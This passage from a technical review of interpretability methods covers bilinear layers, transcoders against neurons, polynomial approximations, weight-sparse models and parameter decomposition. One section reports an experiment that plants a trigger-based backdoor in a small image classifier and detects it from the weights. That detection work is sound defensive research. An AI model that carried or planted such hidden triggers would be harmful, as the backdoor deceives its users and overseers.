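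| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The MLP's weights were identical in all five cases, so the rise from 0.17 to 0.59 must come from the choice of output directions. The usual SAE metrics barely changed, so an analyst could not have told from them that the first SAE's features were so much harder to approximate. The mean correlation was still rising at the end. An explanation of a deep bilinear model therefore depends on how long the SAE was trained as well as on its training text.

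### When eigenvectors mix features

Even with a good output direction, an eigenvector need not stand for one concept. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give two reasons.

First, an eigenvector's dot product with the input is squared, so a single eigenvector can respond to one pattern when the product is positive and to another when it is negative. In the digit models, one eigenvector for the digit 1 contained digits slanted in different directions.

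The second is that the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular, while features in superposition are not. Suppose a layer adds the squares of two features, with unit directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ at an angle of 60 degrees:

$$Q = f_1 f_1^{\top} + f_2 f_2^{\top}.$$

The eigenvectors of this matrix point along $f_1 + f_2$ and $f_1 - f_2$, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. Neither is one of the two features. With three features at 120 degrees in a plane, the example used earlier to explain superposition, the sum is

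$$f_1 f_1^{\top} + f_2 f_2^{\top} + f_3 f_3^{\top} = \tfrac{3}{2}\,I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Now every direction in the plane is an eigenvector, so the decomposition gives no hint of the three features. No other analysis of $Q$ could find them either, because three different directions at 120 degrees would give the same matrix. What singles out the original three is that the inputs tend to lie along them, and this is a fact about the inputs.

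Real examples show the same mixing. In the workshop paper, the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responds to a horizontal line in the middle of the image, so it probably cancels this error. An analyst who looked only at the top positive eigenvector would misjudge what the model classifies as a 1.

In the one-layer language model, Pearce and colleagues decomposed the direction for "swim". The eigenvectors at first responded to grammar that applies to any verb, so they subtracted the average direction of nine other verbs. After that, one eigenvector responded to aquatic animals as subjects, and a negative one to water that people don't swim in, such as rain and puddles. But the top positive eigenvector responded both to "love to" and to people putting on clothes, presumably because "swim" is also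 the start of "swimsuit". They computed the eigenvectors without using any text, but interpreted them by looking at the passages that activated each one most.

Pearce and colleagues suggest decomposing the tensor into sparse parts that need not be perpendicular. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) takes a related approach to activations. It replaces the linear features of an SAE with quadratic ones, which can describe curved sets of activations as well as single directions. The shape of each feature can be read from the autoencoder's weights, but the autoencoder has to be trained on activations.

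### What a bilinear model costs

Few developers would choose a more readable layer if it made their models much worse. Pearce and colleagues trained three versions of a six-layer story model with about 30 million parameters, changing only the activation function in the gated MLPs. ReGLU is the version with a ReLU. The table gives each version's loss (lower is better).

| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
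|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less data, but each of its training steps took longer. Its advantage therefore matters when data are scarce and almost disappears when training time is the constraint. Pearce and colleagues note that faster code for the activation functions could restore the advantage in training time.

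Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, repeated the comparison with models of about 500 million parameters trained on web text. The models with bilinear layers and those with SwiGLU layers took almost the same time to reach a loss of 3.0. These models are still far smaller than current commercial ones.

*Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025), however, describes bilinear layers as performing worse and being less data-efficient than SwiGLU in some settings. It proposes a new activation function for gated layers, meant to match SwiGLU while preserving the weight structure that makes bilinear layers readable.

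A developer could also convert an existing SwiGLU model to a bilinear one. The Swish function in SwiGLU is $a \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta a)$ with $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0$ the sigmoid is always one half, so the function becomes $a/2$ and the layer is bilinear. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama-1.1B, an open model trained on 3 trillion tokens, and lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of further training, then trained it for another 280 million tokens. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than in a copy given the same extra training with $\beta$ unchanged, and the gap was still shrinking. The whole run fitted on a single GPU.

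The conversion takes little compute, but it produces a different model. Its weights explain how the converted MLPs work, but a similar loss does not show that the original MLPs worked the same way. To explain the original model, an analyst has to treat the converted one as a substitute and test it like a transcoder. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) instead uses a formula to derive polynomials from the trained weights of ordinary MLPs, so the model does not need an unconventional architecture to start with.

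### Deeper models and attention

Everything so far explains one MLP at a time. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues also decomposed a stack of two bilinear layers. If $h$ is the output of the first layer, the second layer's contribution to a digit is $\sum_i \lambda_i (q_i \cdot h)^2$. Each $q_i$ is then an output direction for the first layer, with its own eigenvectors $r_{ij}$ and eigenvalues $\mu_{ij}$:

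$$\sum_i \lambda_i \Big( \sum_j \mu_{ij}\,(r_{ij} \cdot x)^2 \Big)^2.$$

For each digit, the second layer typically had one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue. The positive one traced back to sharp strokes specific to the digit, and the negative one to vague shapes resembling it. Pearce and colleagues suggest that this helps the model reject images that only roughly resemble a digit, because something that looks roughly like a 6 activates the vague shapes, which lower the score for 6, but not the sharp strokes that would raise it.

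The number of first-layer eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth. With 300 dimensions, each digit has 90,000 of them in a two-layer model and 27 million in a three-layer model. Pearce and colleagues do not expect this version to scale to large models.

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, avoid building this tree. They designed networks of stacked bilinear layers, called χ-nets, and an algorithm that decomposes all the layers together and ranks the hidden dimensions by importance. Removing the least important dimensions compresses the model. They tested this only on small models, and expect interactions across many layers to be harder to interpret in deeper models. They are also considering using the dataset in the decomposition to account for which inputs actually occur.

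Attention is a further obstacle, because the softmax that normalises its scores is not a polynomial. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use a bilinear form of attention, in which each score is the product of two ordinary dot-product scores, without a softmax. The output is then a polynomial of degree 5 in the input, because four factors come from the scores and one from the vector that the head moves. Riggs found that a model with both bilinear MLPs and bilinear attention needed about 4% more batches of data than the standard one, although it had about 10% more parameters. His smaller models did much worse with bilinear attention, possibly because he had started from settings tuned for softmax. He estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better.

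When models use only polynomials, one can compare whole models from their weights. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define the similarity of two models as the average product of their outputs over random, normally distributed inputs, divided by a factor that keeps the result between −1 and 1. A formula gives this average from the weights, without sampling inputs. The multiplying and averaging toy layers have a similarity of 0, even though both output 1 at $(1, 1)$, because the product of their outputs, $nb(n + b)/2$, averages to zero over these inputs.

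They tested whether this score can detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. They trained a one-layer bilinear classifier on photographs of house numbers, then continued training with a small black diamond in a corner of 10% of the images, all labelled "9". Afterwards, the diamond made the model answer "9" in 96% of cases, while test accuracy on clean images was still 81%. They measured how visible the change was as the average similarity between checkpoints from the same phase of training, minus the average similarity between checkpoints from before the backdoor and those from after it.

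| Comparison | Size of the visible change |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Direct comparison of the weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Weight-based similarity | 0.24 |
| Weight-based similarity, output for "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs worked best, but only for someone who already knew the trigger, because it showed almost nothing on clean images. The weight-based score revealed the change and which output it affected, without any images.

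They also applied the score to language, using a transformer with two layers of bilinear attention and no MLPs. The score distinguished stages of training that comparisons of outputs did not clearly separate. But it gives no extra weight to the inputs a model receives in practice, so a change that matters only on implausible inputs can count as much as one that affects ordinary text. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also say their experiments are better at showing that a model has changed than at identifying the components responsible.

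## Reading an ordinary gated MLP from its neurons

Most deployed language models keep an activation function in their gated MLPs, so an analyst can't rewrite these layers exactly as tables of pairwise interactions. The weights are still partly readable. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a strongly active gated neuron behaves almost like a bilinear one, and that many transcoder features are near copies of single neurons. Where that is true, an analyst could read the neurons directly instead of training a transcoder.

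### The directions a gated neuron responds to

Take one neuron, and let $w$ and $v$ be its rows of the up projection $W$ and the gate projection $V$. With $u = w \cdot x$ and $g = v \cdot x$, its value is

$$a = u\,\sigma(g).$$

The layer adds $a\,p$ to the residual stream, where $p$ is the neuron's column of the down projection $P$. With Swish as $\sigma$, the neuron nearly computes the product $ug$ when $g$ is large and positive, and is nearly off when $g$ is very negative. (Gemma models use GELU, which has a similar shape.)

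| $u$ | $g$ | Gated neuron, $u \cdot \mathrm{Swish}(g)$ | Bilinear neuron, $u \cdot g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15.7 | 16 |
| −4 | 4 | −15.7 | −16 |
| 4 | −4 | −0.3 | −16 |
| −4 | −4 | 0.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

To find the input direction that changes the neuron's value fastest, Shabalin and Piotrowski take the gradient:

1. By the product rule, $\nabla_x a = \sigma(g)\,w + u\,\sigma'(g)\,v$.
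2. For large positive $g$, $\sigma(g) \approx g$ and $\sigma'(g) \approx 1$, so $\nabla_x a \approx g\,w + u\,v$.
3. If $u$ and $g$ are similar in size, this is roughly $g\,(w + v)$ when $u$ is positive and $g\,(w - v)$ when $u$ is negative.

Each neuron thus has two *effective encoders*, $w + v$ for positive values and $w - v$ for negative ones, with output directions $p$ and $-p$. Shabalin and Piotrowski count it as two features. The two encoders are roughly perpendicular when $w$ and $v$ have similar lengths, since $(w+v)\cdot(w-v) = \|w\|^2 - \|v\|^2$. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead attribute this to $w$ and $v$ being roughly perpendicular, which isn't quite the right condition.

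When the lengths are equal, these are also the eigenvector directions of the neuron's symmetric interaction matrix. In a bilinear layer, an eigenvector responds equally to a pattern and its negative. The gate removes most of this ambiguity, because the neuron is nearly off when $u$ and $g$ are both very negative.

In 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average gradient at high activations pointed roughly in the directions the derivation predicts. The derivation doesn't cover weak activations, and if $u$ is much larger than $g$, the gradient turns towards $v$.

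In the toy layer $n \times b$, an effective encoder shows which inputs a neuron uses, but not that the neuron needs both. Suppose a gated neuron has $w = (5, 0)$, $v = (0, 5)$ and an output weight of $1/25$. Its output is 0.99 at $(1, 1)$ and 0.23 at $(0.5, 0.5)$, close to the correct 1 and 0.25. The effective encoder for positive values is $(5, 5)$, which correctly gives weight to both inputs. But its dot product with $(1, 0)$ is half its dot product with $(1, 1)$, while the neuron's output at $(1, 0)$ is zero. To see that both inputs are required, we have to look at $w$ and $v$ separately.

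The same weights also give input-invariant connections between neurons. Ignoring normalisation and any route through attention, an earlier neuron $i$ with value $a_i$ adds $a_i\,(p_i \cdot w_j)$ to $u_j$ and $a_i\,(p_i \cdot v_j)$ to $g_j$ for a later neuron $j$. The dot products are fixed, as in a transcoder, but computing them doesn't require fitting anything to text. The effect on $a_j$ still depends on the other inputs to neuron $j$.

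### Keeping only the strongest neurons

Thousands of neurons are at least slightly active on every token, which is too many to follow, but most of their values are close to zero and a few are large. Shabalin and Piotrowski keep only the $k$ neurons with the largest absolute values on each token, with $k$ between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero. A fixed threshold would not suit every layer, because in Qwen 3 models the smallest absolute value among the kept neurons grows about tenfold from the early to the late layers.

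The neurons' directions come from the weights alone, but which neurons are in the top $k$ depends on the input. As with gradient scores, an analyst can recompute the top $k$ for any input, but a list from one input may not apply to another.

On their own, the top neurons are a poor substitute for the MLP. In Gemma 3 4B, they gave a high KL divergence and an FVU above 1, worse than always giving the average output. Ameisen and colleagues had also found neurons inferior to transcoders on both reconstruction and replacement. The linear correction that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained, mentioned earlier, acts on the pruned output $y$:

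$$\hat y = W_{\text{recon}}\,y + b.$$

It replaces the MLP better than transcoders do but reconstructs the MLP's output less accurately, as already reported for Gemma 3 4B, and the same pattern held in other model families. This is probably because the many weak neurons contribute a large vector that later layers hardly use. Suppose the MLP's output is $(3, 4)$ and later layers use only the first coordinate. A substitute that gives $(3, 0)$ misses 64% of the squared length without changing any prediction. A transcoder trained on squared error still has to use features to reproduce the second coordinate.

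One experiment supports this explanation. Adding a linear path from the MLP's input lowered the FVU but did not improve the KL divergence. The main text says such additions close some of the FVU gap between the neurons and the transcoders, while an appendix says this one brings the neurons' FVU below that of the transcoders. Either way, much of what the weak neurons add seems to be a roughly linear function of the input that matters little for the predictions.

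The correction was trained on web text to reduce KL divergence as well as FVU. The paper describes no such step for the transcoders, so some of the neurons' advantage in replacement may come from the training objective. The correction also makes the substitute depend on data, even though its features do not.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If transcoders find better units than neurons, their features should look different from neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder matches a neuron's effective encoder and its decoder matches the same neuron's output direction, both with a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7. Chance can't explain such values, since two random directions in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B typically have a similarity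 of about 0.02.

Both conditions are necessary. In a sample of features chosen only for having a decoder similar to a neuron's, if the encoders also matched closely, the neuron's value predicted very well when the feature would be active, but otherwise it did so only weakly. Even a good match is not an exact copy, since in one layer of Gemma 3 4B the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron ranked in the top 32.

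The table shows how common neuron features are in some of the transcoders. The first two columns of figures use a threshold of 0.6 at one layer, two-thirds of the way through the model. The last two use the stricter threshold of 0.7 and give averages over each half of the layers.

| Model | % of features, one layer | % of activations, one layer | % of activations, first half | % of activations, second half |
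|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9 | 57.9 | 27 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9 | 63.8 | 22 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6 | 73.7 | 12 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1 | 82.8 | 22 | 55 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 8.0 | 56.1 | 39 | 51 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8 | 57.7 | 46 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4 | 64.9 | 24 | 34 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (cross-layer) | 13.0 | 38.0 | 10 | 25 |

Neuron features make up a minority of the dictionary but are active much more often than other features. Their share of the dictionary rises with model size in the Gemma family, which Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute to larger models having more neurons while the transcoders stay the same width. The paper's headline claim is that neuron features account for over half of all activations in late layers, but this depends on the criterion. With the stricter threshold and an average over the second half of the layers, it holds for 7 of the 13 transcoders,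 and the lowest share is 14%, in Qwen 3 1.7B.

Neuron features are also common in attribution graphs. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the nodes for every transcoder tested except the one for Llama 3.2 1B, where they made up about 38%. In the first third, their share was at most 33%, and heavier pruning of the graphs lowered it further.

#### Agreement with the MLP's gradients

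A transcoder can match the MLP's outputs but respond differently to small changes in the input. To test for this, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the gradient matrix $J(x)$ of the MLP with that of the transcoder, which is a sum over the active features:

$$J_{\text{TC}}(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\,e_i^{\top}.$$

The cosine similarity between the two matrices, treated as long vectors, was only about 0.3 in one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The neuron features alone reached the same value, and all the other features together reached about 0.05. In a comparison with six Gemma transcoders, the MLP's own top neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders in the late layers.

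The neurons' score is not surprising, because keeping the top neurons preserves some of the exact terms in the MLP's gradient. The contrast between the two groups of transcoder features is better evidence, since training fitted both to the same outputs. But the test covers only small changes to the input and does not measure the effect of switching a feature off.

#### Agreement between training runs

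If a feature reflects something in the MLP, a second transcoder trained from a different random seed should find it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders in five sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 active features per token. They counted a feature as shared if the other transcoder had a feature with a similar encoder and decoder. The last column shows the percentage of the MLP's neurons whose output direction matched the decoder of at least one feature. All comparisons use a similarity threshold of 0.7.

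| Features in the transcoder | Shared between seeds | Neuron features | Both | Neurons matched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 78 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 87 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 90 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 93 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 93 |

At every size except the largest, most of the shared features are neuron features. A transcoder with a million features has only about 1,600 more shared features than one a quarter of its size, so the extra width adds few stable features. The 93% figure is less impressive than it looks because it ignores the encoders. The layer has 20,480 neurons if we count positive and negative values separately, but no transcoder had more than 14,200 neuron features.

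These transcoders use TopK. The result is different for JumpReLU, which the public Gemma transcoders use. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had about 67,000 that recurred with another seed, but it had only 13,000 neuron features. Most of its stable features therefore match no single neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain them. This undermines the abstract's claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP.

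Training may also have been too short. In the TopK transcoders, the encoders of features that match no neuron still had a median similarity of 0.48 to their random starting values, while those of neuron features had almost no similarity left to theirs. The run used about 490 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for the skip transcoders of Paulo and colleagues. When the researchers started the encoders at neuron directions instead, 92% stayed close to a neuron, compared with 11% that ended up close to one from random starts. The features a transcoder learns therefore depend partly on where training starts.

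#### An arithmetic example

Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one MLP. Removing those neurons lowers accuracy on addition from about 94% to 24%. In a transcoder for that MLP, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write to the same part of the residual stream. Of these, 63 had decoders similar to those of the 28 neurons.

Removing all 87 features lowered accuracy to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 lowered it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. The researchers regard the 24 as artefacts of incomplete training. But removing them together with the 63 lowered accuracy by about 45 percentage points more than removing the 63 alone, so they seem to matter once the others are gone.

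### What transcoders find that neurons miss

The clearest evidence for transcoders concerns fixed two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each of 1,500 phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained classifiers to distinguish passages containing the phrase from passages with only one of its words in the relevant place. Each classifier used a single neuron or transcoder feature from the first six layers. Since a classifier can do well with a neuron only loosely related to the phrase, they also checked whether the phrase appeared in the passage that most strongly activated the chosen unit.

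In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for none of the neurons. In Qwen 3 4B, the rates were 21.7% for one kind of transcoder, 2.6% for another and 0.6% for neurons. Transcoders can thus represent specific phrases that no single neuron represents, but how often they do depends heavily on their training.

The neurons did better on broader concepts. Across 113 classification tasks, including sentiment, code and toxicity, a single neuron from Gemma 3 4B beat the best single transcoder feature on 70 tasks, lost on 18 and tied on the rest. The other models gave similar results.

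Transcoder features are also easier to understand than neurons across the full range of activation, although the two are about equal at their strongest activations. The evidence comes from a test in which a language model was given ten passages that activate one feature and ten that activate another, and had to assign a further passage to one of the two sets. An analyst who reads only the passages that activate a neuron most strongly will therefore see its behaviour as tidier than it is.

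Early layers are the other weak point. Neuron features are least common there, possibly because early neurons respond to more unrelated things.

A transcoder can combine several ambiguous neurons into one clear feature. When Gemma 3 4B was asked to translate the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 were active on that word. One responds to "red" and "transparent", one to colour words in general, and one to similar-sounding tokens such as "ted" and "teddy". A transcoder had a feature that responded only to "red". The feature's decoder was close to a weighted sum of four neurons' output directions, with the most weight on the first two neurons described above. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure, however, whether the original model represents such features.

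Mixture-of-experts models may reduce the advantage of transcoders. Each layer of such a model has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them, so the model has far more neurons in total. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons from the experts matched 20.1% of the two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the layer has neurons, which in practice rules out transcoders for most mixture-of-experts models.

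### Circuits made of neurons

Two earlier results suggested that neurons are more useful than commonly thought. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) treated thresholded neurons as if they were SAE features and found that they could match or nearly match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues tested whether circuits made of neurons need to be large. They used the subject–verb agreement tasks of Marks and colleagues, but ran them on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they selected neurons using 300 sentence pairs, then tested on 40 others.

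First, they used the hidden values before the down projection as neurons. Previous comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which the activation function doesn't act on. This change made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they replaced integrated gradients with RelP, the relevance patching method described earlier. With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough. The model kept nearly all of its performance on the task when all other MLP neurons were replaced with their average values, and lost nearly all of it when only those 200 were replaced. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller.

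The connections between neurons are less sparse. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections among the top 1,000 neurons to preserve over 80% of performance. A person can read a list of 200 neurons, but a diagram of how those neurons produce each other's values is too large to read.

Their case study used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". The method selected 257 neurons for this prompt. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the neurons' values changed the model's answer for every group except the one for the general concept of a state. One neuron was active on "is" in statements about state capitals, and changing it alone switched the answer from the capital to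 the state for most of the 50 questions they tried.

These circuits need no data to define or fit their features, because the features are the model's own neurons. The analyst does use data to score neurons and connections on chosen prompts, and to describe each neuron from passages that activate it. The Dallas circuit uses 23 neurons chosen by hand from 257, so it isn't a full account of what the MLPs do on that prompt.

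### Approximating the layer with a polynomial

Another way to deal with the activation function is to approximate the whole MLP with the closest linear or quadratic function. Belrose and Rigg derive formulas for this function from the weights in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*. Which function is closest depends on the distribution of inputs, and they use a Gaussian with a given mean and covariance. Among all distributions with that mean and covariance, the Gaussian adds the fewest assumptions.

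For a ReLU layer $f$, the linear case works as follows:

1. Choose $B$ and $c$ to minimise $\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - Bx - c\|^2$. Ordinary regression gives $B = \mathrm{Cov}[f(x), x]\;\mathrm{Cov}[x]^{-1}$.
2. Each neuron's input $y_i$ is a weighted sum of Gaussian values plus a constant, so it is Gaussian too. Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian variables, then gives $\mathrm{Cov}[\mathrm{ReLU}(y_i), x_j] = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}'(y_i)]\;\mathrm{Cov}[y_i, x_j]$.
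3. The derivative of ReLU is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability that the neuron is active. Substituting gives

$$B = W_2\,\bar D\,W_1,$$

where $\bar D$ is a diagonal matrix of these probabilities. This is the gradient matrix $J(x) = W_2\,D(x)\,W_1$ averaged over the assumed inputs. The best linear approximation therefore has the same weakness as any average gradient: it can describe a typical effect that occurs on no particular input.

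The quadratic version adds all products of pairs of inputs to the regression, and the analyst can decompose the result into eigenvectors as in a bilinear layer. The formulas also cover gated layers. Unlike fine-tuning a model into bilinear form, this method leaves the original model unchanged.

The best linear approximation to the toy layer $n \times b$ depends on the assumed input distribution, even though the layer's weights stay the same. If the two inputs are independent with mean zero, the approximation is 0 everywhere. If they are still independent but both have mean one half, it is $(n + b)/2 - 1/4$. A quadratic approximation gives $n \times b$ exactly in both cases, but for a layer that isn't quadratic, it would also depend on the distribution.

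Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on handwritten digits. They assumed the inputs followed a mixture of Gaussians, one for each digit, with the means and covariances of the real images. By the end of the network's training, the quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in its outputs on samples from that mixture. The exact calculation for a mixture required too much computation, so they started from the closed-form solution for standard normal inputs and improved it by training on samples from the mixture.

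Belrose and Rigg also tested the linear approximation by removing its most important input directions from every image. Removing the top four reduced the original network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten brought it close to guessing, although people could still read the digits. They take this as evidence that the approximation captures the network's behaviour out of distribution. The result shows that the network relies on these directions, but removing a few directions from an image of a digit is a mild departure from the original data.

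This method needs no text or images to choose features, and only a mean and a covariance to fit the substitute. The Gaussian assumption would be harder to defend for a transformer than for digits, which suit it unusually well, since people find it hard to tell real digits apart from samples of the Gaussian mixture.

### Training a model with mostly zero weights

Developers can also make a model's weights easier to read by training it with most of them set to zero. Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on Python code while forcing about 99% of its weights to zero. The remaining weights form small circuits that people can read. Drori (2026) trained a similar model on short stories, with about 98% of its weights at zero. For comparison, Drori also trained a dense model with the same architecture.

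Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether the nonzero weights make sense one at a time. They took weights from the MLPs of these three models and of Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model, and tested each as follows:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show these tokens in context to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions. Each function is a guess at the tokens for which the weight matters.
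3. For each function, restore the weight only on the tokens it picks out, and then only on all the other tokens. A good function recovers nearly all of the lost performance in the first case and almost none in the second.
4. Discard functions that pick out more than half of all tokens, and keep the best of the rest.

If $L_0$ is the original loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss when the weight is restored only where function $f$ applies, the recovery is

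$$1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

A weight counts as interpretable if restoring it only on the tokens where it is thought to matter recovers at least 75% of the loss, and restoring it only on the other tokens recovers at most 25%. For example, one weight in the code model matters on the words "import" and "from". Restoring it on those words recovered 100% of the loss, and restoring it everywhere else recovered none.

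The researchers then repeated the scoring on new text. The strictest measure requires the average score over ten further samples to be both high and clearly above chance.

| Model | Same text (%) | New text (%) | Strict measure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

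These are percentages of the nonzero weights tested. The abstract gives 12% to 31% for the sparse models, which does not match the table. Sparse weights are clearly easier to describe than dense ones, but on the strict measure most have no adequate description. Among the weights with the largest effect on the loss, about a quarter have one. The choice of language model changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the four models stayed in the same order.

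Some of the failures may come from the form of the descriptions. The functions refer only to tokens and their positions, so they can't express ideas like "this phrase refers to a person". Even a successful description gives only the inputs on which a weight matters, not what the weight contributes to the computation. In the code model, the nine nonzero input weights of one neuron for numbers had descriptions such as "two-digit number" and "three-digit number". To explain the neuron, an analyst would still have to work out how these inputs combine.

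The weights and their connections are visible without data, but finding out when each one matters requires example text. All the test samples came from the same kind of text as the samples used to write the descriptions, so the study does not test unfamiliar inputs.

Sparsity also makes a model less capable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe this loss only in general terms. They say that a weight-sparse model retains some ability to model language, and that Drori's version, which keeps a dense output layer, loses less capability than a fully sparse model. As with a bilinear model, the developer has to accept the loss before training, and the resulting explanations apply only to the sparse model.

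## Splitting the weight matrices into parts with parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary trained model, unlike weight-sparse training. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any one input.

Parameter decomposition falls between transcoders and reading the weights directly. The parts add up to the model's own matrices and feed its own activation functions, so the method doesn't replace the MLP. But there are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum, and the one the method chooses depends on the text used for the decomposition.

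### One matrix, two ways to divide it

Take a matrix that maps three features into a plane, with its columns at 120 degrees to one another:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix} = [\,f_1 \;\; f_2 \;\; f_3\,].$$

A rank-one matrix is a column vector times a row vector. $W$ has rank 2, so two rank-one matrices are enough to build it, for example one for each row:

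$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

We can also split $W$ into three parts, one for each column: $W = f_1 e_1^\top + f_2 e_2^\top + f_3 e_3^\top$, where $e_i^\top$ is a row with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Both sums equal $W$ exactly, but they differ in which parts we can ablate (set to zero) without changing the output.

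| Input | Row parts needed | Column parts needed |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0, 0)$ | first | first |
| $(0, 1, 0)$ | both | second |
| $(0, 0, 1)$ | both | third |
| $(1, 1, 0)$ | both | first and second |
| $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ | first | all three |

On $(1, 0, 0)$, the second and third column parts multiply zeros, so we can scale either or both by any amount, including zero, without changing the output. The column split is better if most inputs contain a single feature, because it needs only one part for each of those inputs. With the same weights, the row split would be better if most inputs looked like the last row.

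### From whole-model components to rank-one parts

Braun and colleagues proposed the first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025. Each APD component covers all the weights of the model. According to Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, the method aims for a short description of whatever influences the output on each input, using matrix rank as a proxy for length.

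APD was hard to use. Every component took as much memory as the whole model, and the analyst had to guess in advance how many components would be active on each input. The method also picked the active components using gradient attributions, which can be poor estimates of how much the model's output depends on each component.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the large components with rank-one parts of single matrices. They trained small networks to predict which parts weren't needed on each input, and tested the predictions by ablating those parts by random amounts.

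The researchers applied this method, SPD, to toy models whose mechanisms they already knew. One model compressed five features into two dimensions. SPD could use up to 20 parts for the weight matrix, but five matched the matrix's columns almost perfectly and the other 15 shrank to nearly zero. When the researchers inserted a two-by-two identity matrix into the model, SPD used only two parts for it. A transcoder trained on the same step, by contrast, could keep adding narrower features for particular directions.

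Another test used a 50-neuron MLP that had learned to approximate 100 functions. SPD split its input matrix into 100 parts, one for each function, and each part used several neurons. It split the output matrix into 50 parts, but the model needed all of them together, so SPD had effectively left the matrix whole. APD had split the same output matrix into 100 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues think this split was a mistake caused by a badly chosen setting, but SPD also split the matrix too finely when they set its sparsity penalty too high.

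### How adversarial parameter decomposition works

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a whole language model. Their method is adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta.$$

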